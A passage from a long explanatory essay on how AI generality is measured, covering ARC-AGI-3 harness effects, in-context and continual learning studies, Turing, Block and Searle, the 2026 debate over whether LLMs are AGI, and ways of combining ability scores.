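| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

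The score depends heavily on how much the model reasons with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning doesn't always help with the Standard harness, since "none" beat "low". With reasoning set to "none" (bottom row), there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet switching to the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the rest of the history probably accounts for most of that gain.

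With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need to explore more than people do, and concedes that it was wrong about frontier models. Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100% by late November.

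The foundation nonetheless writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which it defines by how efficiently a system can acquire any skill a person can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

### Which score is the model's?

The case for the Standard harness is that every model has the same interface, so differences in score should come from the models and not from the software around them. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many outlets, including The Next Web, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the harnesses were different. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%,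 which is still a very large improvement.

The Provider Adapter measures what people use, which is the reason Burnell and colleagues gave for testing whole systems. OpenAI trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and they run that way in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted this argument after OpenAI published Sol's higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would allow general settings open to every customer if testers report the settings and costs, but he would rule out harnesses made for the benchmark.

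A Duke University harness described in *ARC-AGI-3* shows why that distinction matters. Its designers had worked on three of the public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game outside those three, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation took this as evidence that a handcrafted strategy can solve some games without making the system better at new ones. Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, contain no strategy for any game, and they helped Astra across the whole hidden set.

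Saying that the Standard harness "isolates the model" is slightly misleading, because the harness also gives the model a poor memory. The score therefore partly measures how well a model can write notes to itself. Astra did this rather well, developing a compact shorthand for the positions of controls and the order of planned moves. The human players had no notepad but, unlike the model, they kept their thoughts from one key press to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing an AI system with people.

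Some of the progress might come from training on similar games, in which case the skill was already in *w* before play began. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, suspects this is true of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that these results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Even if Ning is right, training alone can't explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because the weights were the same in both.

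### Is learning in context real learning?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called LLMs' lack of continual learning, the ability to keep building on past experience, a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought the problem might be easier to solve than it looks. The publication Transformer, which reported the exchange, describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. By that definition, a static model can't learn however much its performance improves, so there is nothing to test. The more interesting objection is that context is a poor substitute for learning because it is small and costly, and nothing in it becomes a lasting part of the model.

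A context of a million tokens is small compared with what someone takes in over years in a job, and filling it can make a model perform worse. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher on Epoch's board game when the system compacted the history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the 250,000-token setting. External files get around the context limit only if the system finds the right passage when it needs it.

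The difference in cost is less clear. The model has to process its context to use it, whereas knowledge in the weights adds nothing to the price of an answer. But a system without memory has to work things out again, which also costs money. In the Astra tests, the harness with the better memory was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort.

The remaining issue is that a static model doesn't consolidate what it learns. A person who practises eventually does the job without consulting notes, while a static model needs its notes or history every time. A natural reply is that someone who only wants to know how well the work gets done needn't care where the system stores what it has learned. That person needs to know whether experience improves later performance, and by how much.

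Epoch AI has a good test of this, which uses the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. The portion used takes an experienced player two to four hours, and the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A model plays ten times and can keep what it learns only through compaction and notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts. To measure the benefit of practice, Epoch AI compares this with the same model's score when it gets only two attempts.

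In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The weights stayed fixed during play, so retraining on the game can't explain those gains. The change since July came from newly released models that were better at learning through notes.

Thirteen people also completed the experiment, and the best achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch AI reports that frontier models since Astra have averaged above the median person and have occasionally matched the best one. Astra's first results relied heavily on a single powerful card, which the best human player had also exploited. The researchers have since banned the card so that the test measures broader learning.

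Agents that learn from feedback provide similar evidence. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights used an external memory to record corrections and whether earlier attempts had succeeded. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only retrieve from a fixed collection. With the memory, agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

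These results counter the claim that a static model can't benefit from experience, but they don't show that it can accumulate expertise as a person does over a career. Epoch AI stops at ten playthroughs, after finding that running 18 added little, and Asawa and colleagues mostly use sequences of tens of problems. The objection is strongest for work that depends on years of experience, which no test of this kind has yet covered.

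### Learning after deployment

In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni wrote in Google Research's *The sleep framework* that LLMs "remain largely static" once deployed. Developers update them by releasing new versions. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Someone who used OpenAI's latest model all autumn would have switched to new weights twice, but not because of anything the model had learned at that person's company.

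Developers keep a model's weights fixed partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting and partly to maintain trust. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, explains in the company's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that users expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for each customer, which would make it harder to secure. Developers who release separate versions can test each one before anyone relies on it.

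Researchers are looking for ways to update weights without these problems. In November 2025, Google introduced Hope, a design in which some parts of the network change quickly to handle immediate context and others change slowly to hold more lasting patterns. Goodhart thought the design could reduce forgetting but had not solved it.

Google's sleep framework, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, builds on the same idea. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. During "sleep", it takes no input. The training process moves the new information into previously unused weights, so that it doesn't overwrite older knowledge, and clears the short-term components. The model then generates practice examples that mix different subjects and trains on the most useful ones. In one experiment,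 a model learned to translate a series of new languages while forgetting almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary further training had caused it to forget them. Such a model would be static while awake but would change over repeated sleep periods.

More radically, a model could edit its own weights. Liu (2026) reports in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that an open model with 27 billion weights did this without any training. It received its weights and its graded answers to practice problems, and could run itself to test possible changes. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

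The self-editing described in the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) isn't yet continual learning, because each session began from the original weights and the gains didn't build on one another. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers recommend that a person approve every model that has rewritten itself before anyone uses it, which would bring back the separate, tested versions that developers release now.

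## What matching human outputs does and does not show

Anyone who claims that a model matches human outputs has to specify the tasks and what counts as a match. Doing so doesn't require knowing what happens inside the model. The claim can therefore be tested from outputs alone, but a good result does not by itself show how the model produced them.

### Average error over a set of tasks

A task distribution is the set of tasks a claim is about, with how often each kind occurs. Suppose we draw a task *x* from a distribution *D* and compare the model's output *f*(*x*) with a reference answer *r*(*x*). The penalty ℓ is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't, or something in between for a partly right answer. The model's error is the average penalty:

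error = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *r*(*x*))], with *x* drawn from *D*

A smaller error means that the model approximates the reference more closely on *D*. A model's error rate is defined only for a particular *D*, and changing the mix of tasks can change it a lot.

Imagine a model that gets 99% of familiar tasks right and 59% of unfamiliar ones. If 90% of the tasks are familiar, its accuracy is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

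If only half of them are familiar, it is

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%

The model is the same in both cases. A second model that gets 95% of both kinds right would tie with it on the first mix and score 16 percentage points higher on the second. Someone who knows only the 95% score can't tell which of the two models they have.

It is often hard to know which tasks are familiar to a model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes one check, in which testers hide part of a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models reconstruct missing answer options from MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, far more often than they would by chance. They had probably seen those questions in training, so their MMLU scores are weak evidence of how they handle new ones.

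### Copying people and getting things right

The reference answer *r*(*x*) could be what a person would say or the correct answer. A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

One of the specimen questions in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is to add 34,957 to 70,764. The answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low, perhaps on purpose. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine trying to pass for a person would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A machine meant for doing accounts should never make such mistakes.

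People's judgements also contain biases that few employers would want to copy. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three LLMs rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Some comments carried a label attributing them to a human, an AI or the two together. The labels swayed the people more than the models. A model that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would also have reproduced that bias.

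A model sometimes needs to imitate people, such as when a company wants to predict how customers will react to a letter. For most practical work, though, the question of how closely a model can match human output is better understood as whether its work meets the same standards. A translation should be as accurate as a good translator's, but it doesn't need to contain the same typing errors.

### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

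Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

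Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the contest, so the machine competes only on intellectual ability. Turing also argued that we have no better evidence than this that other people think. We can't observe their thoughts directly. We normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter rule.

Turing's test is more demanding than a list of set questions because the interrogator can follow up, and it would be hard to prepare for every turn the conversation could take. Turing compares it to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student has understood something or just learned it by heart. His imaginary examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. When the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, the examiner points out that Christmas is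 one.

Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed the imitation game. He therefore treated failure as much less informative than success. He also wanted to allow for machines whose workings their builders could not satisfactorily describe, and LLMs fit that description fairly well.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Johnson reports that in a test published in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognized the actual humans as human. A perfect copy of a person would have been judged human only as often as the real people were, so the model was probably matching the judges' idea of a person rather than how people actually respond.

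### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and that how the machine works also matters.

Block starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers stores only the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on.

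Block's imagined machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. He rules out only one way of producing behaviour, and would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

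*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. One might support this by pointing out that a table built for an hour's conversation runs out after an hour. Block answers this kind of point by arguing that people have limits too, since none of us could keep up a conversation for 500 years.

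### Why an LLM can't be a complete table

An LLM with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive any of

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^4,699

sequences of 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages of text. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^1,000 made sense, about 10^3,699 would remain. Smaller cases are hopeless too. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with a reply to every 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, would need 10^400 entries.

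No physical table could hold a reply to every possible input, so an LLM can't contain one. If a model responds sensibly to a wide range of inputs that nobody chose in advance, it must use patterns that many inputs share.

Block recognised the problem of size. He estimated that there are around 10^1,500 meaningful hour-long conversations, but replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, so the counting argument doesn't answer him. Someone who excludes his machine because it would need too much memory has added a condition on what goes on inside it, and has therefore accepted his point that behaviour alone is not enough.

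The counting argument also fails to rule out partial tables. Block suggested that a machine might do as well as most people by combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If a user typed a sentence containing "father", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. An LLM could in principle use a far more sophisticated mixture of the same kind, with stored answers for common questions and shallow patterns for the rest.

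Passing a fixed test is easier still. If someone knows the questions beforehand, a test with 1,000 questions needs a table with only 1,000 entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the example of a multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. The table contains every answer in its range but not the answer to 13 × 12, which someone who knows how to multiply can work out. The same paper cites 2023 research that found large models can store individual training examples as well as more general features. We therefore can't assume that a model uses the same method for every task.

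### Searle's room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one group of symbols with another. He follows the rules to produce written answers that nobody could distinguish from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

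A popular reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even though the man in it doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply usually aren't persuaded, because they think the memorised system might understand something the man doesn't.

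The dispute matters to the philosophy of mind, but it gives no reason to expect bad answers. Searle stipulates that the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's, so anyone who needed only the replies could rely on the room. Block's complete table is just as dependable for conversations up to the length it covers. The practical worry about LLMs is that they match people on the tasks testers have tried but might not on others. Neither thought experiment supports that worry, because each assumes a perfect match.

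### From good performance to general intelligence

In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues apply Turing's reasoning to current LLMs. They first set aside four things that general intelligence doesn't require:

- perfection, since even experts make mistakes
- mastery of every subject, which no person has
- a resemblance to human intelligence in how it works
- superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond those of people

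They argue that general intelligence requires breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They sort the evidence for this into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best LLMs had already reached the first two levels, and pointed out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

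In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence, a critic of the comment, describes its argument as an inference to the best explanation. The argument, as he presents it, is that LLMs solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and carry skills from one area to another. If a person did all this, we would explain it by saying that the person was intelligent, so we should say the models are intelligent by the same standard.

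Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes some of Chen and his co-authors' replies to objections. LLMs need far more data than children do, but someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who takes one year. LLMs don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, if we think of it as a system that gives accurate answers when asked. LLMs make things up, but people also confidently assert false memories.

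The reply about false memories is less convincing than the others. Elisa Freschi, a commenter on the site, objected that AI systems can make completely different types of mistakes from people. A person and an AI system with the same error rate may fail on different tasks, and a supervisor who has learned to look for human mistakes may miss the system's. Testers who record only the average error, and not where the errors fall, won't see this difference.

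### Similar verdicts, different criteria

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to the inference itself because, they write, psychologists learned long ago that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. That didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

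Their main evidence that this applies to LLMs is a study of how people and models judge news sites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked them to classify each site as reliable or unreliable. They compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites by set criteria. Depending on the model, 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable were also classified as unreliable by the model. The models did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of them as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, and right-leaning sites were misclassified most often.

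When the researchers removed the homepages and left only the web addresses, Gemini's agreement with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.77. The models must have been relying heavily on what they had already learned about each site. That would be a poor way to judge a new site, or an old one under new owners, and this reliance could not be seen from the original agreement with the experts.

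A second experiment compared agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 members of the public in Rome. Each person and agent chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. Nearly all of them ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents put a high priority on whether a site discloses who owns and funds it, which people often left out or ranked last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

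Loru and colleagues conclude that the models replace deliberate judgement with statistical plausibility. Their results show that people and models weigh different things, but not that the models' criteria are worse.

On the 27 Italian-language sites that both groups judged, the people's verdicts agreed with NewsGuard's no better than chance. The model recognised all the unreliable sites but also rejected many reliable ones. Professional fact-checkers also look for disclosure of ownership, which the agents ranked highly.

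Another limitation is that the researchers compared the models' criteria with those of the public, whose verdicts were quite different, and not with those of the experts, whose verdicts were similar. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models stayed confident. That is hard to reconcile with the procedure in Rome, where every participant finally had to choose between reliable and unreliable.

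### Does it matter that we built the machine?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors treat people and LLMs as black boxes to compare by their outputs. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds work, so intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do. We already have another explanation for what LLMs do, which is that developers optimised them to predict tokens. Vannacci would want evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for a model's behaviour before crediting the model with intelligence.

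It is hard to see what such evidence could be. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, including anything intelligent it might do. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Token prediction also explains very little about any particular success, because it describes how developers trained the model but not how the model gets from a difficult problem to a correct proof. Bergen, one of the authors Vannacci is answering, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged.

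The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point in the discussion on Daily Nous. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. In his example, a glance is normally enough to recognise an apple in a shop, but not if you know that someone has been filling the shops with convincing fakes. Similarly, an excellent exam result is good evidence of understanding in a student who can't have memorised every past paper, but weaker evidence in a model that may have trained on them.

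This is a reason to change the test rather than to ignore all behaviour. Memorised answers don't explain a good score on new questions. Maudlin wouldn't accept even that score as proof of intelligence, because Block's table could produce the same answers. But he assumes that LLMs produce good outputs without intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accuses Chen and his co-authors of circular reasoning. He argues that engineers design LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so passing a test of whether it looks that way proves nothing.

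The charge has some force against the Turing test, where sounding human is the whole task. It has much less force where the result doesn't depend on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, since code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. He has doubts about work in which language has to convey something, such as an account of police brutality or comfort for a lonely person. Two people could read the same output there and still disagree about whether the model had done the job.

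### Claims that later results have overtaken

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar outputs can come from different processes, and this point doesn't depend on how good the models are. Several of the factual claims they make alongside it do depend on this, and some of those claims are now out of date.

They played down AI proofs of open problems in mathematics, citing Terence Tao's view that these mostly reflected rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, and noting that some of the problems were merely obscure. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems. They added that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. AI's success with major problems also weakens the judgement by Chen and his co-authors that LLMs had reached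 only the first two of their three levels.

The claim that LLMs struggle with long tasks is also less plausible now that leading models do well on ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's board game. Those results are also evidence against a general inability to cope with novelty, at least in games. The studies of workplace automation that the three critics cite date from 2023, before agents could do much.

Other claims have held up better. People still usually decide what an AI system should work on, and Chen and his co-authors agreed that LLMs don't form independent goals but denied that intelligence requires doing so. The findings about news sites come from models that developers have since replaced several times, so it is uncertain how far they apply to current ones.

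### Doing a job and coping with new conditions

A model's outputs are enough to show whether it can do a particular job. A company that wants to sort invoices can try the model on a representative sample of its own invoices and check the results against the correct ones. If the error rate is low enough, it doesn't matter whether the model understands invoices, sorts them as a clerk would, or is just a lookup table.

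That result holds as long as the work stays the same. If the company expands abroad and half its invoices arrive in unfamiliar formats, the model that scored 95% might score 79%. People who can foresee such a change can test for it by collecting foreign invoices and reporting the accuracy on them separately. They still need only the model's outputs, but from the new conditions.

Evidence about how a model produces its answers matters most for conditions that nobody can foresee or safely try out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence about what a model is doing. Behavioural evidence comes from scoring the model's answers. Representational evidence concerns what information its internal activity encodes. Mechanistic evidence shows whether the model uses that information, which researchers test by changing something inside the model and seeing whether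 its behaviour changes.

Examining mechanisms can distinguish systems whose outputs match. For example, a stored multiplication table and a general procedure both correctly answer every multiplication problem up to 12 × 12. If a researcher altered the table's entry for 7 × 8, only that answer would change, whereas disrupting how the procedure carries digits would make many answers wrong. The researcher could then predict which system would correctly answer 13 × 12 without testing either system on it.

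Evidence of this kind is scarce for LLMs and mostly absent for agents. Confidence that a model will cope with unforeseen situations therefore rests largely on how it has handled other situations that were new to it. That is reasonable evidence, much like what an employer has about a new employee, but it gets weaker as conditions differ more from those in the tests.

A claim that a model thinks as people do needs evidence about its process as well as its outputs. Centaur, a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments, predicts people's responses across many tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that this success may simply reflect training to match human behaviour, and needn't mean that Centaur shares the mechanisms that produce it in people.

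But a process doesn't have to be human to be dependable. A pocket calculator multiplies differently from a person, and people can trust it with numbers nobody has multiplied before because engineers know its method works for every number that fits on the display.

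## Three meanings of general and how each is measured

The word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" can refer to three properties. A system has breadth if it does many kinds of task well. In psychology, general intelligence is the *g* factor, a common factor behind people's scores on many different tests. A system might also be general because it learns new skills efficiently, regardless of what it can already do.

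A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a program that passes each request to one of a thousand specialised tools, such as a chess engine, a translator or a tax calculator, has breadth but can't learn.

Test scores can show a common factor even when the programs tested can't learn or do anything except the tests. Suppose ten programs contain parts of the answer keys to the same five exams. One has 10% of every key, another has 20%, and so on up to 100%. A program's score on one exam perfectly predicts its scores on the rest, so a single factor explains all the differences between the programs.

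CompressARC, a program described by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, is close to an example of efficient learning without breadth. For each visual puzzle, it starts with random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes and gives one answer. It solved 20% of the puzzles in one evaluation set this way, but it can't do anything else.

### Breadth and depth

Morris and colleagues treat generality as breadth. In *Levels of AGI*, they pair it with performance, or depth, to make a grid. These are its five AI levels, with some of their examples from 2023:

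| Level | Performance needed | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
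| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

"General" here means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. From "Competent" upwards, systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. A general system's level is the lowest performance it reaches across most tasks, so it may do much better on some of them. In September 2023, leading language models were already "Competent" at short essays and simple coding, but weakness in areas such as mathematics kept them at "Emerging" overall. That rating is out of date now that AI has solved major open problems in mathematics.

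Morris and colleagues want people to judge AGI by its capabilities, not its processes. By this principle, an AGI doesn't have to be conscious, or think or understand as a person does. They argue that capabilities are easier to measure than whether a machine thinks, and matter more for its effects on the world. They allow that research into the inner workings of models might one day make measures of process useful.

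The grid classifies results but is not yet a test, because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and we still call people generally intelligent. Nobody can list every task, so they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. Testers could then show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't.

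Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the grid offers only "narrow" and "general". The criticism seems fair, since a system that handles every kind of office work but can't interpret images doesn't fit well in either column.

### Ten abilities from human testing

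*A Definition of AGI* draws its list of tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and his co-authors left out physical abilities, such as motor skills and touch, and arrived at ten broad abilities worth 10 points each:

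| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
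| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest of several numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

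People grade the systems by hand, using whatever good tests are available, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this more robust than a fixed set of questions, which a developer could train a model to answer. They didn't give the whole battery to people. A score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in every tested area, and many college graduates would presumably score lower. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean it had 57% of a typical person's ability.

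The project's website gives scores for the same two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, which has the higher total, dates from 2025, so some of its low marks probably don't reflect what current models can do. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on inferring an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the hidden rules of whole games.

The score of zero for memory storage is harder to assess because it depends on whether long contexts and saved notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can hide a missing ability and create a brittle illusion of generality. Testers can check how brittle it is by giving the system a task that needs weeks of accumulated information.

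### What an average can hide

Suppose one system scores 60 on all ten abilities, while another scores 100 on six and 0 on the other four. Their ordinary averages are the same:

(10 × 60) / 10 = 60

(6 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 60

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(60¹⁰)^(1/10) = 60

(100⁶ × 0⁴)^(1/10) = 0

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, whereas a single zero in a geometric mean makes the whole score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that an average can hide a serious weakness. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

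Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, *M*ₚ is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The system with ten scores of 60 still gets 60, but the one with six perfect scores and four zeros gets about 16.

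By this measure GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total in the table.) Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the zero for memory storage should make it exactly 0. The 16 comes from replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and a number 1,000 times smaller would have halved the result to 8. The main measure is much less sensitive to this choice, since GPT-5 would get about 22 instead of 24 with a true zero.

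A stricter average can change how much a model appears to improve. Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that its memory storage score has risen from 0 to 30. Based on the scores in the table, that change would raise the ordinary average from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54.

However, the same jump can come from redrawing the list of abilities. An older version of the theory of human abilities, listed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If we merge GPT-5's 0 for storage and 40 for retrieval into one score of 20, its geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities is also 54, even though the model hasn't changed. Because a zero lowers this average so much, the average is only as trustworthy as the decision about how to divide the abilities.

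*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that people should disclose and defend choices made for testing AI, such as how to weight each ability. Psychologists developed the theory of human abilities independently of any argument about AI, but the 10% weight for each ability was chosen for testing AI.

Another option is not to combine results into a total score. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a system's worst result in each family of abilities to pass a threshold, so strength in one family cannot compensate for weakness in another. However, someone still has to choose the families and thresholds.

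### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

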